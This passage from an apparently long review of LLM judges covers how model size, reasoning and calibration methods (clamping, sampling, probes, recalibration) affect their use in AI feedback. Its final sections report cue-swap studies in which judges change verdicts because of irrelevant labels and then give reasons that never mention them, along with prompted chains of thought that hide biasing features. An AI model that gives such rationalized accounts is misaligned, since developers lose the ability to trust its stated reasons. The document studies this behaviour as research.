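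For a direct rating, Qwen3.6-27B answered with a single digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Claude Opus 4.8 does not expose its probabilities, so they averaged eight ratings made with its extended reasoning turned off. For a reasoned rating, each judge wrote three chains of thought, and the researchers averaged the three resulting ratings.

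| Judge | Error, direct | Error, reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

When performance is measured by error instead of accuracy, reasoning closed 20% of the gap between Qwen and an Opus judge that did not reason. But reasoning cut Opus's error by 23% and Qwen's by only 8%, so Qwen was further behind when both judges reasoned than when neither did. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022. The researchers describe the evaluation as small, and the Qwen judge is larger than most of the small judges discussed so far.

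Training helped more. In each of five runs, the researchers used a few hundred critiques to train Qwen to give direct ratings that matched the experts'. Because the experts' own ratings were uncertain, the training target spread some probability over neighbouring digits rather than putting it all on one. Although the trained judge wrote no reasoning, it closed about half the gap to Opus with reasoning. In one run with longer training, its error fell from 0.111 to 0.053.

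Most of the improvement was on poor critiques, especially those written by language models. On one test split, the untrained judge gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, and to 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, the judge gave none of them such a high score. The 29% may be somewhat inflated because the researchers had used judge models to filter the model-written critiques, which favoured ones that judges overrate.

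The untrained judge may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument. The gains from training did not shrink when the researchers reworded the critiques, which suggests the judge learned more than to distrust a certain style. But we can't tell from the ratings whether it now applies widely shared standards more carefully or has picked up these experts' particular view of a good critique.

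Reasoning text can also carry a reading. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, started from datasets in which people had rated stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot replies without recording why. They reconstructed possible reasons in three steps:

1. A large reasoning model rates each item 16 times, following the instructions given to the human raters.
2. A program keeps the first attempt whose rating matches the human one.
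3. An 8B judge, itself already a reasoning model, learns to write that reasoning and then the rating.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two raters by comparing how they order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Training on the reconstructed reasoning raised the 8B judge's average tau from 0.197 to 0.281. Training it on the ratings alone gave 0.191, no better than before.

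This seems to conflict with the result for the conceptual-reasoning judge, which improved greatly when trained on ratings alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their judge trained only on ratings did worse because it could no longer work through intermediate steps. Qwen may also have had an advantage because its training gave partial credit for near misses and it had more than three times as many parameters.

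The match with the human rating is the only evidence that the reconstructed reasoning resembles what a person thought, and a model that attempts a rating 16 times may reach the right number for the wrong reason. Results also varied by criterion, with tau rising from 0.177 to 0.463 for the complexity of short stories but falling from 0.275 to 0.048 for how engaging they were. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the engagement data had too few good examples. Engagement is also a personal reaction, so there may have been no consistent standard for the judge to learn.

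For the datasets that included individual ratings, Zhang and colleagues discarded any item whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1 and used the median rating for each remaining item. This removed many of the cases where people had read the instructions differently. The result is a cleaner test of whether the judge misapplies the instructions, but its score is little evidence of how it handles contested items.

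The researchers also used the same reconstructed reasoning to write clearer rating instructions for four strong models they could not retrain, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361. Since the models did not change, this gain again came from the written criteria.

The engagement ratings show that judges can agree closely with one another but only weakly with people, so agreement among judges is not reliable evidence of accuracy. With the original instructions, the four models scored 0.883 for agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 means identical ratings, but their tau with the human ratings was only 0.303. With the clearer instructions, they agreed less with one another (0.810) and more with people (0.380). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had shared a bias.

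### Cases on which courts split

The most thorough test of model size and reasoning on contested questions comes from law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge dissented in every case, so competent experts disagreed about the same dispute and there is no reference label to score against.

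Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty judge set-ups, varying in size and amount of reasoning, then read the facts with one argument for each party and named a winner. The researchers measured persuadability as how far an advocate's win rate was from 50%, averaged over pairs of advocates. A judge that ignored who wrote the arguments would score 0, and one that always sided with the better advocate would score 0.5. Some persuadability is desirable, because a good judge responds to arguments.

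The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, and neither size nor reasoning had a clear effect. More reasoning made the large commercial judges slightly less persuadable in five of six comparisons, but it made most of the small commercial ones more persuadable. Only one difference was statistically significant. A low score is also ambiguous, since a judge may resist a skilled advocate because it has its own view of the case or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one.

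A second experiment gives a clearer result. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties, which has no legal significance, in the cases argued by their strongest and weakest advocates. The table shows how often the verdict changed. The large judges in the last column used their lowest reasoning setting, which turned reasoning fully off only for the Qwen model.

| Small judge / large judge | Small, little or no reasoning | Small, reasoning | Large, lowest setting |
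|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 / Sonnet 4.5 | 23.3% | 21.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite / 3.1 Pro | 26.1% | 27.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 nano / GPT-5.1 | 57.8% | 31.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B / Qwen3-32B | 28.4% | 31.0% | 19.8% |

Reasoning closed 61% of the gap for GPT-5 nano, which had been reversing its verdict more than half the time, and 25% for Claude Haiku. The gap grew slightly for the other two small judges. In seven of the ten matched pairs of set-ups, which included large and small judges, the set-up that reasoned more changed its verdict more often. Most of these differences are small, but *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that reasoning made verdicts steadier, mainly on mathematics and code. A split appeal has no answer like those in mathematics or code for a judge to work out and hold on to.

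Reasoning also did not stop small judges from changing their verdicts after a one-sided argument. Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for only the other side in a fresh prompt. The large commercial judges changed their verdicts in 7% to 19% of trials. The small judges changed theirs in 29% to 82% of trials with little or no reasoning, and in 44% to 86% with reasoning.

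A judge model can give consistent verdicts even when the question is contested. Given only the facts and the legal issue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget returned its usual verdict in 97% of trials. In the main experiment, it significantly favoured one party in at least 12 of the 15 cases, whichever version of the arguments it read. A developer who saw only these verdicts would have little reason to suspect that the courts had disagreed.

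People did not provide a firmer standard. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments for the same party and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, adjusts such a figure for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people choosing between two options would agree about half the time by luck, so 56% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.116. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The AI judges were therefore responding to something in the arguments that the graduates did not value.

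One candidate is the number of arguments, since all four Qwen set-ups significantly favoured the advocate who made more points. The 8B judge favoured that advocate 56.6% of the time without reasoning and 58.8% with it. Such a judge could favour a response to the Mill Street question because it lists more considerations, and reasoning would not necessarily correct this.

### Who decides whether a response conforms

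Studies of constitutions handle the same difficulty with reference labels in different ways. In *Reflect*, a model checks its answers against a constitution. The researchers wrote the principles themselves, including some deliberately unusual ones such as "Avoid anthropocentrism". GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it conformed to each principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

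Fifty people then rated a sample of responses. They agreed with one another on whether a response violated a principle 85% of the time for one constitution and 80% for the other. They agreed with GPT-4.1 89% and 81% of the time, respectively. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because violations were rare. GPT-4.1 found violations in at most 17% of its ratings in all but one of the study's main conditions, and two raters who each reported a violation at random 10% of the time would agree on 82% of cases. On the full scale, the human raters differed from one another by about one point on average.

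In *Reflect*, the model checked its own answers without reasoning first, because it was prompted to output only the ratings. The follow-up paper by an overlapping team, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained models to draft an answer, write a critique of it against the supplied principles, and revise it. To make the first training examples, a larger model reasoned briefly about each draft before deciding whether to keep it. The two papers do not isolate how adding reasoning affected the quality of the check.

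Bell and colleagues used 157 principles, such as "generate responses that are friendly", that earlier projects had drawn from people's own statements about AI. Claude Opus 4.8 compared how well the finished answers followed a set of principles. The team checked this judge against 162 hired annotators. The judge agreed with the human majority on 73.0% to 78.9% of comparisons, while the annotators' agreement with the majority of the other annotators ranged from 52.2% to 73.0%. This does not show that the judge would treat a minority's reading of a contested principle fairly, because agreeing with the majority means adopting the majority's reading. The team left out legal questions because it had trouble validating the judge on them.

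One experiment by Bell and colleagues comes close to testing whether a small judge can replace a large one. They first trained an 8B assistant to imitate examples written largely by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning with a judge comparing its answers. The judge was either a strong GPT model or the assistant's own 8B starting model. Opus compared the trained assistants' answers with those of the starting model, which had the same principles in its prompt.

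| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.2% |
| Imitation, then the 8B judge | 89.2% |
| Imitation, then the strong judge | 94.7% |

The small judge produced two thirds of the improvement that the strong judge did. It had an easier task than many judges in AI feedback, because it mostly had to tell a draft from its revision. The experiment varied the judge's size but did not test whether reasoning would have produced the remaining third.

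Kyrychenko and colleagues scored their judge against existing datasets of human preferences. The judge, a Llama-3-8B model that gave direct verdicts, agreed with those preferences 57.8% of the time on average. The people had not seen the principles, so a mismatch does not show that the judge misapplied one. With the principle "Choose the response that provides the better answer", the judge matched human choices on helpfulness 68.5% of the time. With a principle against giving financial advice, it matched 51.3% overall. A perfect judge might also score close to 50% on the second principle, since it has little to do with most conversations.

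Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained assistants on sets of principles and asked another copy of Llama-3-8B whether each assistant followed them better than the starting model. The assistant trained on Anthropic's 58 principles won 62.7% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but only 23.3% on ethical sensitivity. They concluded that such models do best with clear, action-based rules. But the judge was small and untested, and may itself have struggled to recognise ethical sensitivity.

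### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the judge's size and its reasoning while it applies principles that came from the public.

| Study | Judge size | Reasoning | Principles from people's statements | Source of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Varied in the full system | Varied by prompt | No | Company lawyers |
| *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* | Two judges | Varied | No | Expert ratings |
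| Zhang and colleagues | Varied, along with other things | Varied in training | No | Human ratings |
| Suttle and Lillis | Varied | Varied | No | None |
| *Reflect* | One judge | Not varied | No | GPT-4.1 |
| Bell and colleagues | Varied in training | Not varied | Yes | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Kyrychenko and colleagues | One judge | Not varied | Some | Earlier human choices |

There is therefore little evidence on the hard case. Only the conceptual-reasoning study lets us directly calculate how much of the gap is closed, as measured against human labels, and it compares just two judges on one kind of material.

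Much of what the missing experiment needs already exists, including the public constitution described by Huang and colleagues and hybrid models in many sizes. The labels would be the main expense, because several members of the public would have to read each principle and judge the same pairs of responses under it. Researchers would also have to keep every vote. Where nearly everyone agreed, they could measure how often the judge misapplied the principle and calculate the gap closed in the usual way. Where people split, a single right answer would be misleading, and it would be fairer to compare the judge's probability for each response with the share of people who chose it.

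## How reasoning changes a judge's confidence

A chain of thought often makes a judge's probability meaningless, so it can't match a divided vote. For a direct verdict, the program reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" before the judge has written anything. After a chain of thought, the judge has usually just written which answer is better, so that answer's letter is almost certain to come next, and its probability reflects little more than what the judge just wrote.

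Accuracy scores don't reveal problems with a judge's confidence because they depend only on which option the judge chose. In AI feedback, the preference model learns from the judge's probabilities, so reasoning could make a small judge more accurate and still make its labels worse to train on.

### Averaging over chains

The probability a developer wants takes account of every chain of thought the judge might have written:

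p(verdict | case) = sum over chains of p(chain | case) × p(verdict | case, chain)

The case consists of the conversation, the principle and the two responses. The first factor is the chance that the judge writes a particular chain, and the second is the chance that it gives the verdict after writing that chain.

Suppose the Mill Street judge identifies the false ambulance claim in 70% of its chains and then chooses A with probability 0.99. In the other 30%, it misses the claim and chooses A with probability 0.01. The average probability of choosing A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, but any single chain gives either 0.99 or 0.01.

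There is evidence that a model's written reasoning almost completely determines its final answer. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used ChaosNLI, a benchmark that records how a crowd's answers are distributed, to separate the effect of the written reasoning from that of the model's own knowledge. The content of the reasoning accounted for about 99% of the variation in final accuracy. The paper concluded that long reasoning makes models good at picking the top answer but poor at estimating how answers are distributed.

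### What the preference model learns from each label

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that when the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. Without reasoning, soft labels (the judge's probabilities) led to much better results than hard ones (0 or 1), which they attributed to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated. With reasoning, clamping the probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and clamping them to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more, so the team used the narrower range for its main results.

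The researchers based these comparisons on their impression of the trained assistants' responses and gave no numbers. They plotted the calibration of their 52-billion-parameter judge and found it reasonably good, but the plot covers only labels made without reasoning.

The preference model's formula shows what clamping does. To exactly fit a label that gives A a probability of p, the model must score A above B by the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The table shows a close case and a clear one, and the judge prefers A in both.

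| Label | Close case | Score difference | Clear case | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| One reasoned verdict | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| Reasoned, clamped to 0.2–0.8 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Reasoned, clamped to 0.4–0.6 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

With direct verdicts, the preference model learns a score difference about 15 times as large for the clear case as for the close one. With a single reasoned verdict, it learns the same very large difference for both. Clamping removes the extremes, but the model still learns the same difference for both cases.

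Averaging over many comparisons can recover some of the lost ranking. If the judge's chains favour A 55% of the time in close cases and 95% of the time in clear ones, the clamped labels average 0.51 and 0.59, which correspond to score differences of 0.04 and 0.36. The preference model can learn these averages if it sees enough similar cases and the judge's chains split in the right proportions. Bai and colleagues saw a related benefit from averaging over principles. A preference model trained on labels from all 16 principles behaved notably more robustly than one trained on labels from a single principle.

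### Expected calibration error

Most studies of calibration report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence, usually ten, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 45 right, and it is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right. Its accuracy in the first group is 75%, which is 0.15 below its confidence, while its accuracy in the second group matches its confidence. The first group makes up 0.6 of the verdicts, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A perfectly calibrated judge has an ECE of 0.

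In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the researcher groups the verdicts, and that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its average accuracy. For example, a judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 0.75 has an ECE of 0. A judge that reports 0.95 for half its verdicts and 0.55 for the rest, and is right at those rates, also has an ECE of 0, but only this second judge's scores give the preference model a way to distinguish clear cases from unclear ones.

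The two judges do differ in Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if wrong). The first judge scores 0.19 and the second 0.15, and lower is better.

Calibration alone may not explain why the tighter clamp worked better. If a judge is right 75% of the time, labels of 0.8 have an ECE of 0.05 and labels of 0.6 have an ECE of 0.15, so clamping to 0.2–0.8 should have corrected the judge's confidence better. Perhaps the judge was right less often on the training comparisons, which were harder to tell apart. Or weaker labels may have reduced the influence of harmlessness in reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues found that assistants trained for too long became overly harsh, or responded to most harmful prompts by telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". If clamping helped by reducing the influence of harmlessness,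 its success is not good evidence that it restored calibration.

### Confidence as reasoning gets longer

A model may become more confident as it reasons because each new sentence builds on the ones before it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes a simplified model in which a language model settles on a hypothesis in its first few words, later text tends to support that hypothesis, and the stated confidence rises although the chance of being right does not.

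One experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions about topics such as counting, logic and spatial relations. Four prompts ranged from requesting an immediate answer to requesting a full solution with several approaches. In response to a follow-up question, the model then rated its confidence from 0 to 1.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.044 |
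| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 0.015 |

Calibration was worst with brief reasoning and best with the longest, so the results don't show calibration steadily worsening as reasoning gets longer. Hiremath and Hiremath call the evidence only indicative. They could use just 42% of the responses, and the filter may have removed hedged answers more often than confident ones. They tested a 70B model only without reasoning, so the study didn't measure how model size changes the effect.

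The ECE figures also conflict with the study's averages. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.49 without reasoning and by 0.245 with the longest reasoning, and ECE can't be smaller than this gap when both are calculated from the same answers. If the gaps are right, the longest reasoning halved the model's overconfidence. Accuracy rose 28 points, while average confidence rose only from about 0.95 to 0.98.

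Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found better evidence of drift on a task that resembles estimating a public's view. They asked models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Recent reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and larger reasoning budgets consistently made them more overconfident. Letting the model search for evidence raised accuracy to 89.3%.

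The difference between the two tasks fits the limit that Zhao and colleagues proved, because a trick question contains everything needed to answer it, but the prompt does not include experts' opinions.

### Judges that produce a probability directly

How a judge reports its confidence also matters. A probability read from the next token after "A is better" will be near 1, but a judge that has to write a number can still put 0.6 after choosing A. Subramanian asked OpenAI's and Anthropic's judges for a written probability and compared them with the study's decision models, which answer in a single pass.

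| Judge | How it gives its probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Single pass | 0.019 |
| DReX-Max | Single pass | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Written after reasoning | 0.038 |
| Kev-4B | Single pass | 0.058 |
| GPT-5.6 | Written directly | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | Written after reasoning | 0.087 |
| Clef | Single pass | 0.132 |

Reasoning halved GPT-5.6's calibration error, so it does not always make calibration worse. However, the reasoning judges ran on fewer of the benchmarks, so their errors are not directly comparable with those of the other judges. Clef, a decision model, had the largest error of any judge, which shows that decision models are not necessarily well calibrated.

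Kev-4B's calibration seems to depend more on its training than on answering in a single pass. Without that training, the 4B Qwen model it was built on had an ECE of 0.204 when it answered through the same interface. But training Kev-4B to make decisions did not teach it to solve problems, and on JudgeBench it was far less accurate than the 4B Qwen judge that reasoned. Subramanian did not report a calibration error for the reasoning judge. At this size, a developer may have to choose between a usable probability and a more accurate verdict.

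If a cheap judge's confidence helps identify its mistakes, it can also handle part of the work and leave the rest to a more expensive judge. Subramanian had decision models judge every pair and sent the least certain ones to Opus 5.5. On the instruction-following test by Zeng and colleagues, pplx-decider, a 27B decision model, matched Opus's 91.7% accuracy by sending it 17% of the pairs. Kev-4B had to send 80% to come within a percentage point, because its confidence was a much less reliable guide to its mistakes.

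### Sampling several chains

Given the formula, an obvious repair is to have the judge reason several times and use the share of verdicts that favor A as the label. If five chains vote 4 to 1 for A, the label is 0.8. That label is very imprecise, with a standard error of the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 5, or about 0.18. A 4 to 1 vote for A would occur 26% of the time if the true share were 0.6 and 20% of the time if it were 0.95. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 64 chains, each using about as much compute as the first.

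*Learning When to Sample* (2026) proposes a way to sample fewer chains. After each sentence of a single chain, the program measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. A small classifier uses the changes in these probabilities, along with features of the wording, to predict whether the answer will be right, and the program samples more chains only when the prediction is doubtful. The researchers tested this on question answering rather than judging.

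Sampling more chains reduces random error but cannot correct a mistake that most of the chains share. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured this at Meta. The judges included an 8B and a 70B Llama that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before a verdict. The paper compared three sources of confidence: the judge's written estimate, the share of ten sampled chains that agreed, and a probe, described below. The table gives the ECE for each.

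| Judge | Test | Written estimate | Ten chains | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Correct answers | 0.213 | 0.260 | 0.069 |
| 8B | Human preferences | 0.188 | 0.311 | 0.066 |
| 8B | JudgeBench | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| 8B | RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.078 | 0.190 |
| 70B | Correct answers | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.018 |
| 70B | Human preferences | 0.120 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| 70B | JudgeBench | 0.155 | 0.204 | 0.074 |
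| 70B | RewardBench | 0.078 | 0.033 | 0.140 |

On most of these tests, ten chains gave a worse estimate than asking the judge directly. Ten samples worked best in a range of 5 to 30, so a shortage of samples was not the main problem. The Llama judges tended to reach the same verdict repeatedly, even when it was wrong. On the first three tests, the 8B judge was also worse calibrated than the 70B judge by either method, although reliable probabilities matter more for the smaller judge.

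Sampling worked better for a 32B Qwen judge on human preferences, with an expected calibration error of 0.083 using ten chains and 0.194 using a written estimate. A developer would therefore need to test sampling on their own judge before relying on it. Lee and colleagues had already found that averaging over several rationales can lower a judge's agreement with people.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts something from another model's internal activations. Radharapu and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from a middle layer of the judge, taken at the last token it wrote. They used verdicts already marked right or wrong and minimised the Brier score. The probe needs only one reasoning chain per case, so it takes about a tenth of the computation of sampling ten.

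The probe was the best calibrated of the three methods on every test except RewardBench. RewardBench is easier, so most verdicts are right and a judge that is always highly confident appears well calibrated, while the probe's confidence was too low.

Despite its low ECE, the probe could barely pick out the 8B judge's errors. On JudgeBench, its AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.55, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.63 for the 70B judge. The probe probably improved the 8B judge's calibration mainly by lowering its confidence on all verdicts, which leaves clear and close cases with similar confidence.

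To use the method, a developer needs access to the judge's activations, which companies that sell models as a service usually don't provide. The developer may also have to train a new probe whenever the judge changes. The probe also needs verdicts with known right answers. Radharapu and colleagues say that it doesn't work in domains without them, which rules it out for much of a public constitution.

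### Recalibrating with a few labels

A simpler fix is to adjust the judge's probabilities with a formula fitted to labelled examples. Platt scaling, a standard version, multiplies the log odds by one number, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability.

If a judge's reasoned verdicts are all 0.99, the formula can only change them all to the same new number. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, that number would be 0.75, which sets a training target of 1.10 for the score difference. This is the same as clamping the verdicts to the judge's measured accuracy instead of a guessed value. A developer could fit the formula separately for each principle to give the judge's labels more weight on principles it applies reliably, but all the cases under one principle would still get equal weight.

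Recalibration is more useful when the original probabilities already distinguish clear cases from close ones. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested recalibration during training by using the recalibrated probabilities as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter decision model, estimated the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem was correct. It averaged its estimates over both orders of the options, and the team then recalibrated them on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models.

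The researchers compared the decision model with an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model. They read the ordinary judge's probabilities from its next token and recalibrated them in the same way. On the answers that the small model wrote during training, the decision model had an ECE of 0.074 and the ordinary judge 0.141.

The better calibration had little measurable effect on the trained model. The model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test before training, 76.8% after training with the decision model, and 75.5% after training with the ordinary judge. The 1.3-point difference was not statistically significant. In 57% of the groups of eight answers used in training, all the answers were right or all were wrong, so neither judge could use those groups to teach the model to prefer right answers over wrong ones.

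How well recalibration worked also depended on the type of question. The decision model's adjustment, fitted on mathematics, reduced its calibration error in the four other domains the team tried, but the ordinary judge's adjustment increased its error in all four. On instruction following, the ordinary judge's ECE rose from 0.199 to 0.300. But the decision model was overconfident when the team trained only on hard problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 although just 17% were correct.

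Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the decision model. They trained one model per reward and did not test a judge that reasons. Their results show that a judge can stay calibrated while the model it trains is changing, at least in mathematics, but not how to get a calibrated probability from a chain of thought.

### Principles that divide the public

Most of these repairs are meant to produce a probability that the verdict is right. But when people disagree about what a principle means, the label should reflect how they are divided. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge. Better reasoning can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

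If 60% of the townspeople would choose Response A in the Mill Street case, and 95% would choose the better response in another case, training on labels that matched the votes would produce score differences of 0.41 and 2.94. Training on one reasoned verdict for the majority's choice produces a difference of 4.60 in both cases, so it pushes the assistant as hard towards the majority's reading of a contested principle as towards a reading that nearly everyone accepts. Clamping the labels to 0.4–0.6 gives the contested case the right score difference by coincidence, but gives the settled case only about a seventh of the difference it should have.

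Sampling more reasoning chains would not reliably show how divided people are, because the share of chains that choose A measures how much the judge's own answers vary. A judge can answer very consistently on a question that divides people, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on Suttle and Lillis's appeals.

How a model was trained seems to affect how well it predicts disagreement among annotators. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared models whose reasoning had been trained on problems with checkable answers and models trained on human feedback. Reasoning made the first group significantly worse at predicting the distribution of labels when annotators were strongly divided, while prompting the second group to reason made its predictions significantly better. Training on problems with one right answer may teach a model to settle on a single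 answer even when there isn't one. Developers often train reasoning models on such problems, so the judges that gain most on mathematics and code may be the least suited to applying contested principles.

The chain may still contain some sign of the disagreement. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that models wrote longer chains about questions on which people's answers varied more, with a rank correlation of up to 0.50. Of 100 chains the researchers read, 90 considered alternative scenarios. Length is a crude signal, because a judge may also write a long chain about a difficult calculation whose answer nobody disputes.

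A developer who knows how people are divided could put that information into the label directly. The judge would apply each reading of the principle separately, and the program would weight the verdicts by the share of people who hold each reading:

label = sum over readings of (share of people with the reading) × p(verdict | case, reading)

If 60% of the townspeople want balance among true claims and 40% want equal space for each side, the judge should choose A under the first reading and B under the second, which gives A a label of about 0.6. The judge's near-certainty after reasoning would do less harm because the judge would answer a narrower question each time. The town would have to vote on readings as well as principles, which the participants in the study by Huang and colleagues did not do.

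## Whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

A judge given one precise reading of a principle may still pick a response for an unrelated reason and then write an argument that cites the reading. This is called a rationalized verdict, because the written reasons did not determine it. Every sentence of the argument may be true, so a developer can't tell from the argument alone what it leaves out.

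A judge's reasons can't have caused its verdict if it wrote the verdict first. When the judge reasons first, its reasoning largely determines the verdict, as in the ChaosNLI experiments, but an irrelevant feature of the prompt can still influence which argument it writes. Experimenters can detect both problems by changing the irrelevant feature and comparing the resulting verdicts and reasons with the originals.

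### The cue-swap design

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, kept two responses fixed and changed only a label attached to each one, which they call a cue. The procedure has three steps:

1. The judge sees a question, two responses and one sentence about each response, for example that Response 1 dates from 2025 and Response 2 from 1950. It names the better response and gives a short reason.
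2. The researchers swap the labels and ask again.
3. They calculate two rates over all the pairs.

verdict shift rate = share choosing Response 1 with the labels one way round − share choosing it with the labels swapped

cue acknowledgment rate = reasons that mention the label ÷ all reasons

The judges, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The table gives the shift towards the first label in each row, in percentage points.

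| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over AI | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| AI over unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-4o chose Response 1 in 72% of the answer pairs when Response 1 was labeled with the later date and in 42% when it was labeled with the earlier one. The texts were the same, so the date must have decided at least 30 of the 100 pairs. If the judge's reasons had been complete, at least 30 of them in each run would have included the date. The acknowledgment rate was zero for both judges under every cue. The judges instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

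The smaller shifts are weak evidence on their own, since each amounts to a few verdicts, but all 16 go in the same direction. Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip but calculate it as a net change. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the true number of flips could be higher.

### Differences between judges

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's date shifts are identical in the two papers, so the second probably reuses runs from the first. The table shows two of the strongest cues on the short stories.

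| Judge | Shift to newer date | Reasons mentioning date | Shift to educated author | Reasons mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The researchers conclude that closed models (the first three) almost never mention the cues, while open ones sometimes do. Among the open models, only Gemma and Qwen mentioned them often, and only on the factual answers, where the date appeared in 46% and 57% of their reasons, respectively. Llama, also open, never mentioned the date. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, which is closed, so the developer does not predict the behaviour either.

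Judges could still be swayed by a cue they mentioned. On the factual answers, Gemma and Qwen shifted by 37 and 32 points towards the newer date. Qwen also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons there, although the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. A mention therefore doesn't show that a cue affected the verdict, and most judges may also be affected by cues they don't mention. Gender labels had little effect on any judge.

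These judges gave their verdict first and their reason second, and none of the six ran as a reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the earlier study, can reason before it answers, but the researchers did not report whether it did and examined only the short reason in its output. The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting an explanation written after a verdict, but they provide little evidence about reasoning written before one.

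Current models may also be less sensitive to such labels. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) measured how often a model abandons its answer after another source disagrees. Calling the source an expert raised that rate by an average of only 2.0 points in four newer models. However, revising an answer is a different task from comparing two responses.

### Reasons written before the answer

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested reasoning written before the answer. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, and the models justified the new answers in their chains of thought without mentioning the features. The study predates reasoning models, so its models reasoned only because they were prompted to.

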